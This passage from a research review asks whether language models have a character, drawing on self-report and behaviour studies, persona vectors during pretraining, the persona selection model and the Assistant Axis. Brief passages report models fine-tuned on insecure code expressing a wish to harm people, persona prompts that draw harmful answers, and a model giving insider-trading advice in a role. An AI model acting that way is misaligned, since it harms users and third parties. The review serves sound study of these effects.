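| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions bore little relation to either group's ratings. Noise in the ratings can't explain this mismatch. Even a perfect self-report would correlate with ratings of reliability r at only about √r. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, so the ceiling was about 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly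 more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its ratings were less reliable, at 0.31, which lowered the ceiling to 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 was about 71% of that ceiling. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a model's replies (0.12).

For responsiveness, the AI judges' ratings matched the self-reports much more closely than human ratings did, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.042, uncorrected for multiple tests). If the difference is real, a researcher who checked the self-reports only against AI judges would conclude that the scale was valid, even though human ratings of the same replies would hardly support that conclusion.

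With only 25 models, several from the same developers, the estimates for the separate scales are imprecise. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average across scales is more informative, because its confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.18) rules out a moderate link overall. The study therefore extends Han and colleagues' conclusion to traits that suit language models better.

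It doesn't contradict the results for specific intentions, since its items cover general tendencies and the models answered them in separate conversations. But the two studies from June reach different conclusions about whether self-reports can help someone choose between models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* describes them as useful for this because differences between the 11 models' self-reports correlated with differences in their behaviour. The results for 25 models offer little support for that, except perhaps on verbosity.

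Self-reports may track behaviour better when the differences between models are extreme than when they are much smaller, as they are between ordinary assistants. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained into harmful behaviour show some awareness of it, and that this awareness shifts when further training corrects the behaviour.

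### The missing comparison for base models

Han and colleagues gave the behavioural tasks only to tuned models, because their self-reports were more stable. The study of planned behaviour included no base models. The results therefore show a gap between self-description and behaviour in tuned models, but not whether or how tuning changed it. Searches found no study in which base models completed both a personality questionnaire and behavioural tasks.

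*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* comes closest to testing this, with four matched pairs of models. As a stand-in for behaviour, it measures the probability each model assigns to five possible replies to each of 104 real requests from users and advice columns. Human raters had already linked the replies to values and traits. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, but in eight tuned models, the ranking of values from the replies correlated at only about 0.3 with the ranking from the questionnaires.

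In the matched pairs, tuning raised questionnaire scores for socially desirable traits and values in 11 of 12 comparisons. The probabilities of the matching replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Across all ten values, the changes in reply probabilities were similar from pair to pair (average cosine similarity 0.78) but unrelated to the changes in questionnaire scores (−0.10). Tuning thus seems to have changed the replies and the questionnaire scores in different ways.

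This is useful evidence, but the similarity between pairs may partly reflect the length of the replies. The main score is the sum of the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens. If tuning lowers each token's log-probability by a similar amount, long replies lose the most, and any value whose replies are long will fall in every pair. The method also measures a preference among prepared replies, which may differ from what a model would write or do.

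A full comparison would need to give the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model both the questionnaire and the tasks, in plain-text and chat formats. It would also need to keep the speaker the same, because a base model may answer the questionnaire as one person and play the card game as another, and a low correlation could then just reflect the change of speaker. Starting both documents with the same description would fix this, but the description itself could then produce the consistency, as it could in the reliability tests, so the study would also need neutral openings.

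The tasks would need changes too. On the sycophancy task of Han and colleagues, a model that answers yes or no at random ends up agreeing with the user half the time, so a base model could look very sycophantic without being influenced at all. A better measure compares the same dilemma with the user on each side:

influence = logit P(yes | user favours yes) − logit P(yes | user favours no)

where logit p = ln[p/(1 − p)]. This is 0 for a model that ignores the user, whether it answers at random or has a firm view. Lack of ability need not rule out base models either. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier work in which they were much better than tuned models at predicting people's opinions without examples.

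The most direct test would be to check whether the pairs with the largest change in self-description also have the largest change in behaviour. Six pairs, the number in the study by Han and colleagues, would be far too few, because a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.40 would take nearly 50 pairs, which is feasible only with open models.

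## Whether a character exists only after post-training

Results like these invite the conclusion that a language model has no character until its developers tune it. Character here means a set of dispositions that a model has by default, and that shows in what it does as well as in how it describes itself. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Base models show no consistent profile on questionnaires.
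2. A model with a character would show one.
3. Tuned models show a consistent profile.
4. That profile belongs to a character.

The argument is valid. The first two premises imply that base models have no character, and the last two imply that tuned models have one. But either conclusion could be true without the other. For example, base and tuned models might both lack a character, in which case post-training doesn't produce one.

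### Many characters or none

The claim that base models show no consistent profile holds best for older models. Llama 2 base models gave answers almost unrelated to the trait being measured, but Qwen and Gemma base models from 2024 and 2025 already rated values items partly by content. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that answering by content isn't the same as having a profile, because a model could answer each item sensibly for a different speaker. But this reply makes the argument depend more on the premise that a model with a character would show a consistent profile.

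The simulator view, which writers on AI have discussed since 2022, gives a reason to doubt that premise. It separates the model from the speakers in the text it produces, so each speaker may have a definite personality while the model has none. The model is a general rule for continuing documents, much like the laws of physics, and the speakers are like the things those laws govern. A base model can write a scene in which two people want opposite things, then drop both when the scene changes. Its training does not lead it to favour either of them.

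Shanahan and colleagues (2023) made a related proposal. As summarized in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), they argue that role-play and simulation are useful perspectives for understanding how language models behave. Role-play can suggest an actor who has a personality offstage, which the simulator view doesn't assume. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) leaves open which picture fits today's assistants. At one extreme, the model has aims of its own and uses the assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles a neutral operating system that runs the assistant.

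A questionnaire can miss characters that depend on context. Suppose a prompt fits an extremely extraverted speaker and an extremely introverted one equally well. On an eight-item extraversion scale, the extravert scores 5 on every item after reverse-keyed items are flipped, and the introvert scores 1.

| | Each item in a new document | All items in one document |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3 | 3 |
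| Correlation between items | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the scale score | 0.71 | 2.00 |

When each item starts a new document, a base model in effect draws a new speaker for each one, so the answers don't agree with each other even though each speaker is consistent. When all the items are in one document, the first answer establishes who is speaking. Presenting items separately is sensible for a respondent who stays the same, but with a base model it may remove the earlier answers, which are the only thing keeping the speaker the same.

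Llama 2's base models had alphas near zero even when each prompt began with a biography, which should have kept the speaker consistent across items. A supporter of the simulator view could argue that a peanut allergy and a wish for a ferret are weak evidence about extraversion, so the model still draws a largely new speaker for each item. But even a vague biography should have visibly raised alpha on a 60-item scale. If it determined only 5% of the variance in the item scores, and the rest was independent from item to item, alpha would be 0.76. Tuned models also got high alphas with the same biographies. The biographies must therefore have had almost no effect on the Llama 2 base models' recorded answers.

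Trouble with the answer format is a better explanation. The researchers recorded only each model's top choice, so their data don't show whether a biography shifted the probabilities without changing that choice. The labels and order of the options can easily outweigh such a weak effect in a base model. The newer base models that Hsu and colleagues tested did much better when given a list of a student's answers to continue. The failure with biographies is therefore good evidence that the older models couldn't play a described person on request, but much weaker evidence about what newer base models can do in a suitable document.

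None of this shows that base models have a character in the sense defined above. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, the personality came from the student's answers in the prompt, so it wasn't the model's default. Base models may well have no character of their own, but an inconsistent profile doesn't establish this, because a model that can't represent any character could produce the same scores as one that can represent thousands.

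### Whether a tuned model's profile is a personality

Tuned models have steadier and more desirable scores than base models, but the scores are not steady enough to count as a consistent profile. They still change with the number of items in a prompt, the order of the questions and whether the model reasons first, and response bias accounts for most of the differences between these models. Even if tuned models do have a consistent profile, it might not belong to a character.

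The position paper *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, March 2026) takes six characteristics that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits and compares each with the research on Big Five tests of language models.

| Characteristic | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Traits are internal factors that underlie a person's answers | Some studies found acceptable internal consistency and stable relationships between tests | Answers vary considerably between test formats, and models may be poor at introspection |
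| Traits are stable over time | Some repeated tests gave similar scores | Another study found limited stability, and researchers have rarely reported the usual test–retest coefficients |
| Traits are consistent across situations | Very little | Scores change with the wording, the personality a prompt assigns and the conversation partner |
| Traits distinguish individuals | Some studies found different profiles for different models | Most found the same socially desirable pattern |
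| Traits influence and predict behaviour | Personalities assigned by a prompt affected writing and risk-taking | Self-reported traits did not consistently predict behaviour |
| Trait words summarise a person's behaviour well | None cited | Items about parties or belongings don't apply, and models often refuse to answer |

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that language models don't fully meet any of the six criteria, so the tests don't measure anything equivalent to human personality. This is a strong objection to calling a chatbot extraverted in the same sense as a person. But some of the criteria aren't necessary for having a character. If every developer trained its assistant to be calm and kind, each assistant could have those traits by default, even though a test could hardly tell the assistants apart because measuring a trait depends on differences between individuals.

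The evidence on consistency across situations also mixes score changes that a prompt asks for with changes that it doesn't. A model that answers as an introvert when told to is following an instruction, and people can do the same on a questionnaire without lacking a personality. Scores also change without such an instruction, for example after a slight rewording or during a conversation with a different partner, and this is stronger evidence against a consistent personality.

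The behavioural criterion comes closest to the definition of character used here. Tuned models' self-descriptions on broad traits mostly fail to predict their behaviour, which is the most serious problem for the premise that a tuned model's profile belongs to a character. The models may still have characters, because a model could behave in steady and distinctive ways and describe itself badly. Zierahn and colleagues allow for something like this. They suggest looking for stable characteristics specific to language models, such as how strictly a model follows instructions, and testing them against the same six criteria.

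### Trait directions that form early in training

Questionnaires record only a model's answers, but researchers with access to its weights can also examine its internal activity. At each token, every layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in this space, called a persona vector. If a trait's direction already exists in the base model, post-training can't have created it.

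Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, investigated when such directions form. They used OLMo-3 7B, whose developers have published copies saved throughout its training, and studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to behave in a certain way, so the researchers gave them text to continue. For example, one text described a man called Alex as malicious, and another described him as kind. Each ended with the start of a sentence about Alex in some situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash.

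A second language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept those that clearly showed the intended behaviour and made sense, then calculated

v = average activity for the trait − average activity for its opposite

To test whether the direction affected the model's output, they added it to the activity h at one layer while the model wrote:

h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

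Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the usual size of the activity at that layer, and c sets the strength. For three of the four traits, c was 0.5 in the OLMo base models, so the added vector was half the usual size of the activity.

The method first worked after 0.22% of pretraining (about 13 billion of roughly 6 trillion tokens). Earlier copies of the model wrote too incoherently to test, so the directions may have formed sooner. Random directions of the same size and directions calculated after shuffling the labels on the continuations had little effect, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large. Directions from early base models also changed the output of the fully tuned model, and directions from later in pretraining had a stronger effect.

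Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it appears. Several of their own results make this too simple:

- The figure of 0.22% fits the easiest traits. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.
- The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a large space would usually be close to 0, so there was a real resemblance, but the directions still changed a great deal.
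- In a second model, Apertus 8B, the earliest available copy had already seen 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of its pretraining. The directions for most traits carried over to the tuned version. For evil, however, directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it.

The researchers also compared three successive stages of OLMo's post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened steering's effect only on impoliteness. The effects on evil and sycophancy fell mainly during preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further.

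The directions for evil came from text about a fictional person. They show that the model can distinguish malicious behaviour from kind behaviour, but this doesn't make the model evil. Without steering, the finished base model's continuations scored below 2 out of 100 for evil on average. A character also requires a default level for each trait, which these experiments weren't designed to explain. *Alignment Pretraining* is better evidence on defaults. Tice and colleagues found that text about AI in the pretraining data changed base models' answers to dark triad questions, although post-training removed most of the differences.

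### Selecting a character or creating one

If a base model can already represent helpful, calm and honest speakers, post-training may only make one of them the usual speaker. Marks and colleagues defend a version of this idea. In their formal statement of the persona selection model, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the assistant in a dialogue. Each training example then serves as evidence. It raises the weight of personas that would give that answer and lowers the weight of those that wouldn't. In symbols:

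P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(answer 1 | question 1, persona) × P(answer 2 | question 2, persona) × ...

Post-training can appear to create a character when it has only made an existing one more likely. Suppose a base model assigns a 1% probability to the speaker in a dialogue being patient and honest, and each training answer is twice as likely to come from such a speaker as from any other. After ten examples, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of 91%. This speaker would be almost undetectable in questionnaire responses before training and would dominate them afterwards, although the set of possible speakers hasn't changed.

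To tell whether post-training selects an existing character or creates one, researchers need to look at behaviour that the training examples didn't cover. If training builds each habit separately, narrow training should have mostly narrow effects, but if it selects a speaker, it should also bring out that speaker's other traits. Marks and colleagues cite several experiments that fit the second prediction. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which makes writing it innocent. A model trained to use outdated names for birds claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century. Another model was trained only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no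 examples of this.

These experiments are good evidence that models learn which traits go together before tuning, and that tuning uses these associations. They don't show that every tuned character existed beforehand. Under the persona selection model, post-training can refine a persona and add abilities that no earlier persona had, such as a particular developer's format for calling software tools. If training can refine a persona far enough, the difference between selecting and creating one becomes a matter of degree. Marks and colleagues also don't claim that the assistant is a single coherent persona in every context, or that the assistant persona explains everything the system does.

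The theory is hard to refute with examples of strange behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant but did it badly. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and unhuman behaviour counts as poor acting, only a quite specific prediction can test it. Marks and colleagues also note that the evidence from inside models may be biased, because features that survive from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features that tuning adds.

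#### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tried to locate the assistant among the characters a model can play. They had tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five system prompts, and the researchers averaged its internal activity over the replies that fitted the role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the roles differ most.

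In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as bard and ghost, to professional ones, such as reviewer and consultant. The roles fell in a very similar order across models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered without a role, their activity was almost at the professional end of this direction but nearer the middle of the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity without a role minus the average for fully played roles. This axis was closely aligned with the main direction in each model.

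This axis is related to behaviour, which questionnaire scores often aren't. Prompts that told a model to play someone likely to comply with harmful requests got harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without a role. Pushing the model's activity towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much less common. In another test, the researchers raised the activity's position along the axis only when it fell below a set limit. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

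Lu and colleagues tested in two ways whether the same structure exists before tuning. First, they fed the tuned Gemma model's replies to its base version and found nearly identical main directions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the text of the replies already differed between characters such as a ghost and a consultant, and any capable language model should represent that difference. In the second, more convincing test, they used the axis from tuned models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The base models wrote 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength.

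Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant inherits much from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and gets other features, such as being an AI, during post-training.

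The steered self-descriptions only partly match the questionnaire profile. Agreeable words became more common in both base models, and words for neuroticism became less common in Gemma. But Gemma's speakers also mentioned extraverted traits less often, and Llama's mentioned openness less often, whereas in the regression by Han and colleagues, higher openness was the strongest sign that a model was tuned. The models and methods differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat the questionnaire profile as a direct measure of the assistant's character.

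#### How firmly the default holds

A character should also persist when nobody asks the model to play someone else. To test this, Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply.

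Lu and colleagues describe the models as only loosely tethered to the assistant, but in one of their examples, the model partly returned to it. A prompt had cast Qwen as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and at first it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activity returned to the usual assistant range, although nobody had told it to drop the role. It then refused a new harmful request in half of the runs. This suggests that the assistant is a default that can return under ordinary conditions, rather than a speaker made up for one prompt, even if an unusual conversation can displace it.

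People act differently with a distressed friend than at work, so a model can have a character even if its behavior shifts somewhat. But the evidence for a default assistant character comes from only three open models without reasoning, and simulated users may steer conversations in ways that real users don't.

### Four test cases

People who agree about these results can still disagree about whether a model has a character. Four cases help show where they disagree. The simplest is a program that answers 4 to every item. It gets the same Big Five profile every time, with its highest score on openness, but nobody would call it curious. A consistent profile is therefore not enough for a character. The program also fails the definition used here, because it does nothing that could show a disposition. Meyer and colleagues found something very close to this case in five tuned models.

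The other three cases distinguish between the main positions on what post-training does. The table gives the most natural prediction for each position, though a supporter could often adjust that prediction.

| Case | If post-training creates the character | If post-training selects the character | If only speakers in a text have characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A base model continues an assistant's transcript | It copies the assistant's style, but its answers and behaviour remain unsteady | Its answers and behaviour come close to those of the tuned model, with more variation | Its answers follow the transcript and change when the transcript changes |
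| A tuned model receives plain text without chat markers | Much of the profile remains, because training has changed the model itself | The profile remains where the text could plausibly come from the assistant | The profile depends on who seems to be speaking |
| A base model learns only the answer format | It gives usable answers but shows no consistent profile | A profile appears if the format suggests a certain kind of speaker | It gives usable answers whose profile varies with the document |

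#### A base model continuing an assistant's transcript

Developers prompted base models to act as assistants before post-training became standard. According to Marks and colleagues, Askell and others built an assistant in 2021 by placing 14 conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. A base model can therefore produce helpful answers, at least when its prompt contains enough examples. Tice and colleagues used a more limited version of this method, telling their base models that they were AI systems. The pretraining text affected those models' answers, which is consistent with the idea that a model bases the assistant character on its training text.

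A stronger trial would put a questionnaire and several behavioural tasks after the 14 conversations, then repeat everything with the assistant in those conversations rewritten as competent but rude. If the answers and the behaviour both changed to match the rude assistant, that would show that the base model can sustain a character. But the character would come from the transcript, so it wouldn't be the model's default.

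#### A tuned model without its chat format

Hsu and colleagues tested part of this case by giving base and tuned models the same text without chat markers. The tuned models still drew stronger connections between a student's traits than the base models did, so some effects of tuning persist outside the chat format. But the models were answering as students, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant's own profile also persists. Marks and colleagues accept that certain inputs make a tuned model write like a base model, so their theory doesn't require the assistant to appear for every input.

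The word "default" is ambiguous in this case. A user who opens a chatbot always gets the chat format, so it is reasonable to call the assistant that appears there the default. A researcher who sends plain text to the same weights may get a different speaker. If the assistant appears only after the chat markers, then it depends on context, much as the base model's assistant depends on its 14 conversations. But post-training has stored the connection between the markers and the assistant in the weights, so nobody has to supply examples. This is a smaller change than going from no character to having one.

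#### A model trained only on the answer format

Flan-PaLM came close to this case, since its tuning used language tasks instead of conversations with an assistant. But its prompts included biographies, so its more coherent answers don't show what it was like by default. Besides teaching a format, ordinary instruction data can give a model a stance on political topics, as Bhatia and colleagues found.

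A cleaner version would train a base model to rate things unrelated to personality, such as an animal's weight, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the examples would reverse the scale, so the model would have to attend to what the options mean. The model would then take a Big Five test without a persona, in several kinds of document. If it still showed no consistent profile, trouble with the rating format couldn't explain why base models lack one.

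A calm, kind and organised profile would be harder to interpret. The base model might already have had this profile without being able to express it, or the training might have led it to answer as a cooperative person would, since careful answers to dull questions suggest that kind of person. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two more copies on the same ratings, adding a friendly word before each rating for one copy and a curt word for the other. If the two copies showed different personalities, even this minimal training would have helped determine which personality the model expressed.
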